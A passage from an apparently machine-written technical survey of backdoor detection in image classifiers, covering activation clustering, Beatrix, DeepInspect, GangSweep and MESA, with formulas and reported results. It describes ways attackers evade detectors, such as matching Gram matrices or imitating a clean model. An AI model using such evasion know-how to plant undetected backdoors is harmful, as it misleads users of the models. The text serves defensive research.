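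Activation clustering also struggles when very few of the images are poisoned. In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) shrank nine of the ten MNIST classes, then relabelled some of their images as the tenth. Activation clustering found 61.8% of the poisoned images when the large class was twice the size of the others, 31.5% when it was 100 times the size, and only 0.1% at 200 times. In data this uneven, poisoning 0.3% of the training set was enough for an attack success rate above 95%. K-means tends to produce two sizeable groups, so it probably splits the clean images and leaves the few poisoned ones mixed in with them.

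Tamang trained five control networks on clean CIFAR-10, changing only the random seed. Three runs produced no false alarms, but the other two flagged 1,731 and 1,499 of the 50,000 images. Tamang suggests that some networks happen to form subgroups within a class, for instance of near-duplicate photographs, but did not confirm this.

*Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports a similar problem with the silhouette score. Its experiments used triggers found in networks that nobody had tampered with, a case activation clustering was not designed for. The score could not separate clean image sets from sets containing triggered images, because many clean sets scored as high or higher.

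Other recent results are much better. In *NCCR* (2025), activation clustering scored between 0.983 and 0.999, where 1 is perfect, against four attacks on CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. Three of the triggers (a faint blended pattern, a wave pattern and a reflection) can spread over the whole image. Such triggers are therefore not necessarily a problem for activation clustering, though they are for Neural Cleanse. But when Lin and colleagues used the same kind of wave pattern on mildly uneven CIFAR-10 data, activation clustering found only 66.7% of the poisoned images and wrongly flagged 16.3% of the clean ones.

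### Beatrix: comparing Gram matrices

*The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method designed for triggers that differ from image to image. Its main test is the input-aware attack, in which the attacker trains a generator together with the classifier. The generator produces a separate trigger for each image, and a trigger made for one image rarely works on another, so Neural Cleanse has no single pattern to find.

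Beatrix describes an image by its Gram matrix, the same table of products between feature channels that style transfer uses. If $v$ holds the responses of a layer's $n$ channels at every position, Beatrix computes

$$G^{(p)} = \big(v^{p}\,(v^{p})^{\top}\big)^{1/p}$$

for $p = 1, 2, \dots, P$, where the powers and roots apply to each entry separately. With $p = 1$ this is the ordinary Gram matrix. Higher values of $p$ give more weight to the strongest responses. The matrix is symmetric, so Beatrix keeps only the diagonal and one side of it, and joins the results for all values of $p$ into one long list $s$. Ma and colleagues first used $P = 9$ but found that detection hardly improved beyond $P = 4$.

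The defender then needs to know what is normal for each class. For every entry $j$ of the list, Beatrix takes the median over the clean images of that class and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which Neural Cleanse also uses. The normal range runs from $a_j$, which is ten MADs below the median, to $b_j$, ten MADs above it. A new image is compared with the class that the network assigns to it, and each entry contributes

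$$\delta_j = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a_j \le s_j \le b_j \\ (a_j - s_j)/a_j & \text{if } s_j < a_j \\ (s_j - b_j)/b_j & \text{if } s_j > b_j \end{cases}$$

If an entry has a median of 6 and a MAD of 0.2, its normal range is 4 to 8. A value of 7 contributes 0, and a value of 12 contributes (12 − 8)/8, or 0.5. The image's deviation is the average of these contributions over all entries.

To set the threshold, the defender repeatedly holds back some clean images, computes the normal ranges from the rest and measures how far the held-back images deviate. A threshold at the 95th percentile of these deviations should wrongly flag about 5% of clean images. Ma and colleagues used 30 clean images per class for most experiments. Eight were enough to identify the target class, and the method still worked when five of the 30 were secretly poisoned.

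Once enough images have passed through the system, Beatrix can also identify the target class. It divides the images assigned to each class into normal and deviating ones, then measures how much the two groups' distributions differ, without assuming a particular shape for either. A class is suspect if its result is an outlier among all classes. The cutoff for the anomaly index is $e^2$, or about 7.4, which is much stricter than the cutoff of 2 in Neural Cleanse.

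### Why products reveal what averages miss

Ma and colleagues argue that earlier methods mostly compare the average activations of clean and poisoned images. For a vector of activations $x$ with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the expected table of products is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[x x^{\top}\big] = \mu\mu^{\top} + \Sigma$$

The first term depends only on the average activations. The second measures how activations vary together, so two groups of images with the same averages can have different tables.

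A layer with two filters and four positions shows how this can happen. Suppose both filters respond with (2, 0, 2, 0) to a clean image, but the second responds with (0, 2, 0, 2) to a triggered one while the first stays the same. Each filter has an average response of 1 in both images. Multiplying the two filters' responses at each position and adding the results gives 4 + 0 + 4 + 0 = 8 for the clean image and 0 for the triggered one, because the filters no longer respond in the same places. Many networks average each filter's responses over all positions just before the final layer. In such a network, activation clustering could not distinguish these two images.

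Activation clustering works best when poisoned images resemble one another, and they do so less when the trigger varies from image to image. Beatrix only requires each triggered image to differ from the clean images of its predicted class. In Ma and colleagues' plots for the input-aware attack on CIFAR-10, clean and triggered images overlap when described by their activations but separate when described by their Gram matrices.

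### How the two methods compare

Ma and colleagues trained 212 networks with fixed triggers and 53 with input-aware triggers. They also tested 20 networks with an attack that hides a text string in each image as invisible noise. The table gives F1 scores for identifying the target class. An F1 score combines the share of target classes found with the share of flagged classes that were actually targets.

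| Trigger and dataset | Neural Cleanse | Activation clustering | Beatrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, GTSRB | 75.4% | 92.5% | 96.8% |
| Fixed, CIFAR-10 | 66.7% | 79.1% | 92.7% |
| Input-aware, GTSRB | 12.4% | 11.1% | 91.1% |
| Input-aware, CIFAR-10 | 30.8% | 42.1% | 90.9% |
| Hidden string, ImageNet | 21.9% | 50.7% | 91.9% |

Activation clustering's low scores come mostly from false alarms. With input-aware triggers on traffic signs, it flagged 32 of the 43 target classes, but its 6% precision means it also flagged about 500 of the 1,806 clean classes. Ma and colleagues judged the clusters by silhouette score. Chen and colleagues recommend exclusionary reclassification instead, which might have raised fewer false alarms. Activation clustering also assumes that the attacker can only alter the data, whereas the input-aware attacker controls the training.

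When tested on single images, half of which carried input-aware triggers, Beatrix had F1 scores of 99.8% on traffic signs and 97.2% on CIFAR-10. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, it caught 89.9% of images with a warping trigger and 92.1% of images where the trigger was an aeroplane and a car in the same picture.

Beatrix should detect style triggers well, because restyling an image changes its Gram matrices. Ma and colleagues did not test photo filters or style transfer. Their closest case is a trigger made of realistic reflections, like those in a photo taken through a window. Beatrix caught 99.99% of these images with 5% false alarms. They also randomly changed the brightness, contrast and colours of the clean reference images, and the target class still stood out. However, such varied references widen the range that counts as normal, which might make a sepia trigger harder to detect.

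An attacker who knows about Beatrix can train the network to give triggered images the same Gram matrices as clean images of the target class. Ma and colleagues tried this, putting increasing weight on matching the matrices. At the highest weight that left a working classifier, Beatrix caught only 14.0% of triggered CIFAR-10 images with 1% false alarms, but accuracy on clean images fell to 69.5%, which a buyer would notice. Half that weight may be more dangerous, because clean accuracy was 89.8%, only about four points below that of the ordinary backdoored network, while the attack still worked on 94.6% of triggered images and Beatrix caught only 51.7%.

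### Beatrix in a 2026 comparison

In *SCR*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested Beatrix as a way of cleaning training sets, with 30 clean images per class. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes) and Tiny ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). The table shows the share of poisoned images that Beatrix found for five of their twelve attacks, and the average over all attacks on each dataset.

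| Trigger | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch (BadNets) | 62.4% | 26.5% | 99.9% |
| Coarser colour levels (BPP) | 98.4% | 2.6% | 99.9% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 58.4% | 14.4% | 5.8% |
| Active for one source class only (TaCT) | 46.5% | 3.2% | 35.0% |
| Altered attributes of the object (BAAT) | 89.6% | 94.0% | 0.0% |
| Average over all attacks | 81.2% | 37.4% | 53.7% |

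These results vary far more than those of Ma and colleagues. Poisoning rates differ between some columns, but this is unlikely to explain the colour trigger's drop from 98.4% to 2.6%, because its poisoning rate was 1% on all three datasets. Beatrix therefore cannot be relied on to detect whole-image colour changes, even though it uses the Gram matrix and this trigger is the closest of the twelve to a style trigger. The near-perfect result for patches on Tiny ImageNet is misleading, because Beatrix also flagged 51.5% of the clean images in that test.

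Yang and colleagues compared Beatrix with their own detector, which found an average of more than 99.5% of poisoned images on each dataset. They attribute the weakness of existing detectors to natural variation within a class, which can hide poisoned images and make unusual clean ones look suspicious. They also tested a version of Beatrix that retrains the network to strengthen the activations linked to the backdoor. This raised the average detection rate to 68.8% on CIFAR-100 and 77.8% on Tiny ImageNet, but it requires the training set.

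## DeepInspect: generating triggers without the training data

The methods described so far need either clean images or images that contain the trigger, and someone who has downloaded a finished model may have neither. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2019) instead makes its own images from the classifier. It then trains one generator to produce triggers for every class and checks whether one class has unusually small triggers. Using a single generator also avoids the separate search that Neural Cleanse runs for each class.

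### Making substitute images by model inversion

Model inversion reconstructs images resembling a network's training data from the network itself. It is best known as a privacy attack, because it can expose sensitive training data. DeepInspect uses a version from 2015 by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart. For each class $t$, it adjusts an image $x$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$c(x) = 1 - f_t(x) + \mathrm{AuxInfo}(x)$$

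where $f_t(x)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $t$. The last term is optional and holds anything else the defender knows about the images. Without it, an image that the classifier considers 30% likely to be a stop sign has a cost of 0.7, and changing the pixels to raise that probability brings the cost towards 0. When they measured running times, Chen, Fu and colleagues made five such images per class.

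The generator then adds its triggers to the inverted images instead of clean ones. The inverted images may be poor substitutes for photographs. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Black-Box Model Inversion Attacks* (2023) notes that early inversion methods could not reconstruct high-dimensional data from complex models, even with full access to them. Many later methods therefore rely on a generative model, such as a GAN trained on public data.

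Dong, Yang and colleagues (2021) faced a similar problem in *Black-box Detection of Backdoor Attacks with Limited Information and Data*. They made substitute images by adjusting random noise until the classifier assigned it to the desired class. This worked for small pictures but poorly for 224×224-pixel photographs, so for those they used images from BigGAN, an existing generator. Three of the five networks in the DeepInspect experiments take 224×224-pixel images.

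### Training the trigger generator

The generator $G(z, t)$ receives a list of random numbers $z$ and a class $t$, and outputs a trigger of the same size as the input image. Because the class is part of its input, it is called a conditional generator. Training picks $t$ at random, so the same network learns to produce triggers for all classes. DeepInspect adds each trigger to an inverted image and passes the sum $x' = x + G(z,t)$ to the inspected classifier $D$. The generator then minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

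$$L = L_{\text{trigger}} + \gamma_1 L_{\text{GAN}} + \gamma_2 L_{\text{pert}}$$

$$L_{\text{trigger}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[-\log D_t(x')\big]$$

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[(D_{\text{prob}}(x') - 1)^2\big]$$

$$L_{\text{pert}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\max(0,\; \lVert G(z,t)\rVert_1 - \tau)\big]$$

The target-class loss $L_{\text{trigger}}$ penalizes triggers that don't work. It is about 4.6 when the classifier gives class $t$ a probability of 1%, and about 0.1 at 90%. The adversarial loss $L_{\text{GAN}}$ is meant to penalize triggers that make the image look artificial. The size loss $L_{\text{pert}}$ keeps the generator from redrawing the whole image, but it penalizes only size above a threshold $\tau$. With a threshold of 20, the size loss is 6 for a trigger of size 26 and 0 for a trigger of size 15. Chen, Fu and colleagues chose the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the triggers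 succeed on at least 95% of images.

The paper calls this a conditional GAN with the classifier as a "fixed discriminator". It is not a GAN in the usual sense, because DeepInspect never updates the classifier, and the classifier has outputs for "stop sign" and "speed limit" but none for "real image". The paper does not explain which output $D_{\text{prob}}$ refers to. If it is the probability of class $t$, the adversarial loss largely duplicates the target-class loss, since both are lowest when that probability is 1. Either way, the classifier is never trained to recognise artificial-looking triggers, so it is doubtful that the adversarial loss makes the triggers more natural.

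None of the three losses rewards variety, so the generator may collapse and return the same trigger for a class regardless of $z$. MESA and GangSweep, two other generator-based methods, are designed to recover several triggers.

Style triggers are also a problem for DeepInspect. The generator does not take the image as input, so for a given $z$ and $t$ it adds the same values to every picture. Like the fixed pattern in Neural Cleanse, these values can only approximate a colour filter, and the size loss penalises changes to the whole image. Chen, Fu and colleagues tested only square triggers and a watermark.

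### Large images and the outlier test

A generator needs more layers to output a trigger for a 224×224-pixel photograph, and Chen, Fu and colleagues found that training one took too much computation and was unstable. For large images they therefore used an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses an image into a short code and a decoder rebuilds the image from it. They trained the autoencoder on the inverted images and placed its decoder between the generator and the classifier. The generator then only has to output a short code, which the decoder expands into a full-size trigger. This probably limits the search, because a decoder trained on inverted images may be unable to produce patterns unlike those in them.

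After training, DeepInspect compares trigger sizes across classes, as measured by the size loss. It applies the same kind of median-based test as Neural Cleanse, but only to classes whose triggers are smaller than the median, and flags any class with an anomaly index above 2. Chen, Fu and colleagues describe this cutoff as a 5% significance level, assuming that the sizes are normally distributed. If they were, about 2.3% of values would fall more than two standard deviations below the centre, so a clean network with 1,000 classes should produce about 23 false alarms. Their clean networks produced none, so the sizes evidently were not normally distributed, and the significance level is a poor guide to how many false alarms to expect.

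### Results on five backdoored networks

Chen, Fu and colleagues planted a backdoor in each of five networks. Two of the networks are face recognisers, which use the same Trojan Attack triggers that Wang and colleagues had tested with Neural Cleanse.

| Network | Classes | Trigger | Anomaly index | Running time compared with Neural Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 4×4 pixels | 3.59 | 1.7 times slower |
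| GTSRB | 43 | 4×4 pixels | 3.15 | 1.2 times slower |
| ResNet-18 | 1,000 | 40×40 pixels | 3.82 | 5.3 times faster |
| Trojan Square (faces) | 2,622 | Square, 7% of the image | 6.91 | 9.7 times faster |
| Trojan Watermark (faces) | 2,622 | Watermark, 7% of the image | 6.68 | 9.7 times faster |

All five backdoored networks scored above the cutoff of 2, and all the clean versions scored below it. But with only five backdoored networks, a method that detects just 55% of backdoors would still have a one in twenty chance of finding them all. Chen, Fu and colleagues repeated each detection experiment ten times and averaged the results, which reduces the effect of randomness in the search but doesn't show how well the method would work on other backdoors. By comparison, Guo, Wang and colleagues tested TABOR on 100 backdoored networks.

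DeepInspect runs faster than Neural Cleanse when there are many classes. *DeepInspect* doesn't say whether its comparison used the shortcut that made Neural Cleanse four times faster on a face recogniser. If it didn't, a similar saving would reduce DeepInspect's advantage to about 1.3 times on ResNet-18 and 2.4 times on the face networks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *An Adaptive Black-box Backdoor Detection Method for Deep Neural Networks*, which shares two authors with *DeepInspect*, concede that its running time increases significantly for large models.

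Chen, Fu and colleagues tested white squares of different sizes as triggers on traffic signs. DeepInspect detected every size, including 16×16 pixels, a quarter of the image. Neural Cleanse, which had to use inverted images in this comparison, missed the squares of 2×2, 12×12 and 16×16 pixels. With clean images, Wang and colleagues had used Neural Cleanse to detect squares of up to 14×14 pixels on the same dataset, and Chen, Fu and colleagues report that the two methods perform comparably when clean data is available. DeepInspect's advantage therefore seems to come from working better with poor images.

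The DeepInspect paper also tests a trigger that sends each image to a random class from a set of targets. On MNIST, DeepInspect detected the backdoor with three and five target classes but missed it with seven. Neural Cleanse missed it in all three cases. The median-based test requires most classes to be clean, which is no longer true when seven of the ten are targets.

The generator can also supply triggers for repairing the network. Chen, Fu and colleagues added them to some of the inverted images, kept the correct labels and retrained each network for ten passes through the data. The success rate of the attacker's trigger fell from at least 97.4% to between 7.4% and 9.7%, while accuracy on clean images changed by at most one percentage point. With clean data, they could reduce the success rate further, to about 3%.

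The DeepInspect paper does not report what retraining on the inverted images alone would achieve. As with Neural Cleanse, the repair results for the two Trojan Attack networks are therefore weak evidence of the generated triggers' quality. None of the experiments directly measures how closely the generated triggers resemble the attacker's.

### Does DeepInspect work on a black-box model?

Chen, Fu and colleagues describe DeepInspect as a black-box method that needs only the input size, the number of classes and the classifier's confidence scores. They suggest that a third party could offer it as a service with nothing more than access to the model's query interface. But the generator learns by gradient descent. If $\phi$ stands for its weights, the chain rule gives

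$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial D}\cdot\frac{\partial D}{\partial x'}\cdot\frac{\partial G}{\partial \phi}$$

The defender can compute the first factor from the confidence scores and the last from the generator, which they own. The middle factor is how much each score changes when a given pixel changes. Computing it normally requires the classifier's weights, and a single set of confidence scores isn't enough.

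The defender could estimate this factor by changing one pixel value at a time and querying the classifier after each change. At every training step, this would take 3,072 extra queries for each traffic-sign image or 150,528 for each photograph. *DeepInspect* describes no such procedure. Its model inversion step has the same problem because it also uses gradient descent.

Later authors mostly reject the black-box label. Dong and colleagues point out that *DeepInspect* uses "black-box" to mean having no clean dataset, while the method still needs the model's gradients. *AEVA* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2021) says the method is not strictly black-box because it needs the model's parameters to train the generator. The survey *Model Inversion Attacks* (2024) defines a black-box attacker as one who cannot compute gradients through the model, even with access to full confidence scores, which would exclude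 DeepInspect. Zhang and colleagues still classify it as black-box.

Detecting backdoors from confidence scores alone is possible with a different search. Dong and colleagues keep the objective of Neural Cleanse but estimate its gradient from queries. For a trigger pattern with parameters $\theta$, they draw $k = 50$ random changes $\varepsilon_j$, measure the loss $F$ after each one and compute

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{k\sigma}\sum_{j=1}^{k} F(\theta + \sigma\varepsilon_j)\,\varepsilon_j$$

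where $\sigma$ sets the size of the changes. If brightening a corner tends to raise the loss, the estimate points towards a brighter corner, and the search moves the other way. A similar estimate, with pixels switched on and off at random, updates the mask.

Of 572 clean and backdoored networks, this method correctly classified 97.5% of those trained on CIFAR-10, 100% of those trained on traffic signs and 96.0% of those trained on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. Neural Cleanse, which had access to the gradients, scored 95.0%, 100% and 96.0%. Replacing the clean images with synthetic ones lowered only the ImageNet score, to 95.5%. These experiments used small patches as triggers, so they don't show that the method can find a style trigger.

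Other methods also avoid gradients through the inspected model. *DeBackdoor* (2025) uses simulated annealing, which tries random changes to a candidate trigger and sometimes accepts a worse one to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum. AEVA needs only the predicted class, not confidence scores, but it assumes 40 clean images per class. For model inversion, *GAMIN* (Aïvodji, Gambs and Ther, 2019) trains a surrogate of the target network together with a generator. It recovered recognisable digits for up to 60% of the labels on MNIST, so even simple images are hard to reconstruct without access to the model's internals.

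DeepInspect is best understood as a white-box method that needs no data. It is still useful to someone who has downloaded a model, because they have the weights, but it would not help a customer who can only send images to a company's server.

### When model inversion reveals the trigger

DeepInspect uses inverted images only as a background for its triggers, but such images can also reveal the trigger itself. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (Berta, Danner and colleagues, 2025) studies backdoors in which the attacker adds a whole category of unrelated pictures to one class. In one example, a CIFAR-10 classifier learns to label pictures of fruit and vegetables as "horse". These backdoors, like natural-feature triggers, have no added pattern to reconstruct.

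If inversion only asks for an image that the classifier labels "horse", it may return something like an ordinary horse. Berta and colleagues therefore look for images that the classifier confidently assigns to the class but represents differently from real members of it. They start with a real horse picture and its activations $h$ in the layer before the output. They then search for other activations $\hat{h}$ that minimise

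$$\gamma \cos(h, \hat{h}) - p_y(\hat{h})$$

where $p_y(\hat{h})$ is the probability of "horse" given those activations, and the cosine is high when $h$ and $\hat{h}$ point in similar directions. The second step finds an image that produces the new activations. Here a small generator network draws the image, and the search adjusts the generator's weights instead of the pixels, which makes the result more realistic.

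For the backdoored classifier, this produced fruit-like images that activated the "horse" class. They could give a person an idea of the hidden category, although Berta and colleagues show this for only one combination of classes and did not test whether people recognised it. The classifier had also been through adversarial training, which makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its input.

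An automatic backdoor detector feeds the inverted images to the suspect model and to clean reference models and measures how much their outputs differ. In tests on sets of 14 clean and 14 backdoored networks, it classified 26 of 28 correctly on CIFAR-10 but only 15 of 28 on a face dataset, which is about as good as guessing. Ordinary test images worked as well as inverted ones on CIFAR-10, and better when the networks had been adversarially trained.

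Inverted images were more useful when the attacker tried to hide the backdoor by training the network to imitate a clean model's outputs on clean images. On a mixture of 25 clean networks and 25 with ordinary or hidden backdoors, detection was 86% accurate with inverted images and 74% accurate with test images. K-Arm, which searches for small triggers, did no better than chance. Simpler versions of the inversion, including one without the generator and one that did not optimize for unusual activations, generally performed worse. Hiding the backdoor more strongly made the inverted images less fruit-like but made the backdoor harder to activate.

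This detector needs far more than DeepInspect does. Berta and colleagues designed it for a consumer protection authority that secretly tests a company's training service, so the authority supplies the clean training set and knows how the company should train the model. The authority must also train its own clean and backdoored reference models, which takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model. Someone who downloads a finished classifier usually could not do this, but with the weights and a few clean images of each class, they could still generate the inverted images and look at them.

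## MESA and GangSweep: recovering several triggers from one model

Trigger inversion normally returns one trigger per class in each run, but a model may respond to many. Neural Cleanse recovered one of nine planted squares per run, and TABOR recovered one of two. DeepInspect trains a generator but doesn't reward it for variety. MESA adds such a reward, while GangSweep trains a generator that produces a separate change for each image.

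### One planted trigger, many working ones

In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) planted a single 3×3-pixel trigger in a CIFAR-10 classifier and reconstructed it repeatedly from different random starting points. The reconstructions varied but formed a continuous set of patterns, many of which worked better than the original trigger. The network had generalised from that trigger, much as it generalises from training photographs. When the set is wide, a single reconstruction is unlikely to closely resemble the attacker's pattern.

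A 3×3 colour patch consists of 27 numbers, so it is a point in a 27-dimensional space. Let $F(x)$ be the share of images that patch $x$ moves into the target class. Qiao and colleagues want a generator that can produce every working patch, and produces those with a higher $F(x)$ more often. They call this distribution of patches the valid trigger distribution. An ordinary GAN can't learn it because it needs real examples to train on, and nobody has a collection of valid triggers, since even the attacker knows only one.

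MESA, short for max-entropy staircase approximator, replaces the examples with thresholds on $F$. For each threshold $\beta_i$, it trains a sub-model, a small generator that should output all patches with $F(x) > \beta_i$ equally often. Suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. A patch that works on 95% of images is in the sets for all three thresholds, one that works on 85% is in two, one at 60% is in one, and one at 30% is in none. If the defender draws from each sub-model in proportion to the size of its set, these four patches appear in the ratio 3:2:1:0. Adding thresholds makes the steps in this distribution finer, so it approaches the shape of $F$.

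Each sub-model $G_i$ turns random numbers $z$ into a patch and learns by minimising

$$L_i = \max\big(0,\; \beta_i - F(G_i(z))\big) - \alpha\, \hat{H}(G_i)$$

The first term penalizes a patch only if it scores below the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a patch that scores 0.6 adds 0.2 to the loss, while patches that score 0.85 and 0.99 add nothing. A success rate has no useful gradient, so training uses the classifier's probability for the target class instead.

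The second term, $\hat{H}$, rewards variety by estimating the entropy of the generator's output, which is higher when the patches are more spread out. Qiao and colleagues compute the estimate by training another network to match patches with the random numbers that produced them. If the generator had collapsed and always returned the same patch, this network could not tell which numbers produced it, and the estimate would be low. With $\alpha = 0$ the patches gathered at a few points, and with $\alpha = 10$ they spread so far that many no longer worked. Most of the experiments use $\alpha = 0.1$. Qiao and colleagues also skip the exact weights and either use one sub-model or mix the sub-models in roughly equal parts.

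### What MESA recovered

There are 512 ways to colour a 3×3 patch in black and white, or 51 if rotations, mirror images and colour inversions count as the same pattern. Qiao and colleagues tested each of the 51 in its own CIFAR-10 network. They stamped the pattern at random positions on 1% of the training images, and the average attack success rate was 98.7%.

To find the target class, they ran MESA once for each of the ten classes. Patches generated for the true target moved at least 94.3% of images into that class on average, compared with at most 5.8% for patches generated for other classes. Neural Cleanse can enlarge its mask until it works for any class, but MESA keeps the patch at 3×3 pixels, which is too small to move most images into a clean class. A high success rate therefore identifies the target, provided the defender knows roughly how large the trigger is. MESA also assumed the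 attacker's stamping rule, which overwrites the pixels at a random position.

Qiao and colleagues then retrained each network on correctly labelled images carrying generated patches. For comparison, they retrained on a single patch found by optimising pixels directly, as in Neural Cleanse but without the mask. They repeated this baseline ten times per network. With a threshold of 0.9, MESA reduced the success rate of the attacker's trigger to 3.4% on average and 5.9% in the worst case. Retraining with the attacker's own trigger reduced it to 2.4% on average. The single patch did about as well as MESA on some patterns, but in its worst run the trigger still succeeded more than 51% of the time. The worst case matters more than the average because a defender who doesn't know the attacker's trigger can't tell a good run from a bad one.

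The checkerboard pattern shows why one patch may not be enough. The network trained on it also responded to the inverse checkerboard, in which every pixel has the opposite colour, and to some patterns in between. Retraining on one checkerboard may not remove the response to the other.

However, each of these networks had only one planted trigger, and MESA recovered variants of it. The entropy term should also help with two separate triggers for the same class if they are the same size, but the experiments don't include such a case.

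In the published NeurIPS reviews of *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019), one reviewer worried that MESA's computation might grow in proportion to the number of patterns it has to cover. A trigger the size of a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values instead of 27. Style triggers raise a further problem because MESA overwrites whatever is under the patch, so a patch as large as the image would leave nothing of the original. Qiao and colleagues propose a larger generator and adjustable transparency as future work.

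### How GangSweep generates and judges its masks

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *GangSweep*, give the generator a clean image instead of random numbers. The generator outputs a change $G(x)$ of the same size, which they call a perturbation mask and add to the image. They train one generator for each suspected target class $t$ by minimising

$$L = \lVert G(x) \rVert_2 + \alpha \max\Big(0,\; \max_{i \neq t} f_i(x') - f_t(x')\Big), \qquad x' = x + G(x)$$

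averaged over the images. The first term is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, and it keeps the mask small. The second is the target class's deficit against its strongest rival. If the classifier gives the target a probability of 0.2 and another class 0.7, the loss is 0.5. Once the target leads, the loss is 0, and only the pressure to shrink the mask remains. Training starts with $\alpha = 2$. After that, $\alpha$ is ½ whenever the size term is the larger of the two and 2 whenever it is the smaller, which keeps them in balance.

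If the network has a backdoor, the generator for the target class can use nearly the same mask for every image. On a backdoored MNIST network, it drew the planted trigger in the corner for both a 2 and a 6. The generator for a clean class produced quite different masks for the two digits. Zhu and colleagues base three measures on this difference.

GangSweep tests persistence, meaning whether masks are interchangeable between images. It makes a mask from one image, stamps it on other images of the same source class, and measures what share of them the network classifies as the suspected target. It examines the network further only if this share exceeds 90% for some class.

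Shift distance and shift variance use the classifier's scores $\varphi$ before it converts them to probabilities:

$$D = \max \varphi(x') - \max \varphi(x), \qquad V = \operatorname{var}\big(\varphi(x') - \varphi(x)\big)$$

Suppose a clean image has scores of 12, 3 and 1 for three classes. A planted trigger for the third class might change them to 2, 1 and 30, giving a shift distance of 18. If the third class were clean, a mask for it would only have to make its score slightly higher than the others. The scores might then be 6, 2 and 7, giving a shift distance of −5. Shift variance measures how much the change in scores varies between images, and it should be low if the same trigger causes the change each time.

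For both measures, Zhu and colleagues compute how far each class lies from the median of all classes, in the same units as Neural Cleanse. The anomaly index is the average of the two results, and a class with an index above 2 counts as a target. They report what each measure flags on its own for three networks:

| Network | Planted triggers | Target class | Persistence | Shift distance | Shift variance | Combined index |
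|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ten classes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 and 7 (8.1) | None (1.37) | 1 (4.39) |
| GTSRB | 2 | 37 | 37 | 37 (7.47) | 38 (2.09) | 37 (3.63) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 4 | 0, 1, 2 and 4 | 4 (4.37) | None (1.48) | 4 (2.27) |

Persistence alone flags four of the ten classes in the CIFAR-10 network, but three of them are clean. For these three classes too, a mask made for one image worked on more than 90% of the other images. These masks are universal perturbations, which clean networks also have.

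Shift variance seems to contribute little, and it never identified the right class by itself. The combined index implies that the target's variance score was about 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and −0.2 on traffic signs, both close to the median. In all three networks, the true target was the only class that both persistence and shift distance flagged. Averaging in the variance lowered the CIFAR-10 index from a comfortable 4.37 to 2.27.

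### Large and transparent triggers

GangSweep should work better on large triggers than Neural Cleanse does, because its index does not depend directly on the size of the mask. Zhu and colleagues compared the two on traffic signs. In one series of tests, they enlarged a Firefox logo in the corner of the 32×32-pixel images. In the other, they stretched the logo over the whole image and made it increasingly transparent.

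| Trigger | GangSweep index | Neural Cleanse index |
|---|---|---|
| Logo, 4×4 pixels | 8.66 | 2.56 |
| Logo, 8×8 | 5.91 | 2.21 |
| Logo, 12×12 | 8.47 | 1.8 (missed) |
| Logo, 16×16 | 2.55 | 1.6 (missed) |
| Whole image, transparency 0.1 | 8.47 | 5.47 |
| Whole image, transparency 0.2 | 6.75 | 3.06 (also flagged a clean class) |
| Whole image, transparency 0.4 | 3.35 | 1.8 (missed) |
| Whole image, transparency 0.6 | 2.10 | 1.6 (missed) |

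GangSweep detected all eight backdoors, and Neural Cleanse missed four. But GangSweep's scores for the largest logo and the most transparent one were barely above the detection threshold of 2. Zhu and colleagues averaged their detection results over ten runs, and an average of 2.10 could easily include runs below 2, in which a defender would have missed the backdoor. They did not test logos larger than a quarter of the image or more transparent than 0.6.

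Some of these numbers are puzzling. Neural Cleanse detected white squares of up to 14×14 pixels on the same dataset in its original experiments, so its failure at 12×12 may depend on the trigger's pattern or on the implementation. Its index was higher for the least transparent logo over the whole image (5.47) than for the 4×4 logo (2.56), although its test is designed to detect small masks. The values 8.47, 1.8 and 1.6 occur in both series, for different triggers and different target classes, which may be a coincidence or a copying error.

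Of the triggers Zhu and colleagues tested, the transparent logo is the closest to a style trigger, because it covers the whole image and leaves the picture visible. However, it is still a fixed pattern, blended into every image in the same way. They did not test photo filters or style transfer.

GangSweep's generator is better suited to filter triggers than those of MESA and DeepInspect, because it takes the image as input and can change a dark pixel differently from a light one. But a sepia filter requires a different mask for every photograph, and applying one photograph's mask to another would leave a faint image of the first on the second. Even a generator that had learned the filter perfectly might therefore fall short of the persistence measure's 90% threshold and never be tested on the other two measures.

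### Several triggers for one class

Zhu and colleagues also planted white squares in several corners of CIFAR-10 images, all with the same target class. For one network, they put the square at random in the bottom left or bottom right corner, and either square alone activated the backdoor. GangSweep's masks showed both squares, while Neural Cleanse returned a single mask in an unrelated place.

GangSweep's loss, unlike MESA's, doesn't reward variety, so it isn't obvious why GangSweep finds the second square. Zhu and colleagues attribute this result to the shape of the loss surface. In their plots, Neural Cleanse reaches a large flat region where any one trigger is enough and the gradient vanishes, while GangSweep's loss still slopes towards a minimum.

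The choice of norm may also play a part. Take a white square of 16 pixels at full strength, in greyscale. Its L1 norm is 16 and its L2 norm is √16, or 4. Two such squares at half strength still have an L1 norm of 16, but their L2 norm is only √(32 × 0.25), or about 2.8. GangSweep's size term would therefore steer it towards the two faint squares if they activated the backdoor as well as the one bright square, whereas the L1 norm in Neural Cleanse penalises both patterns equally. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

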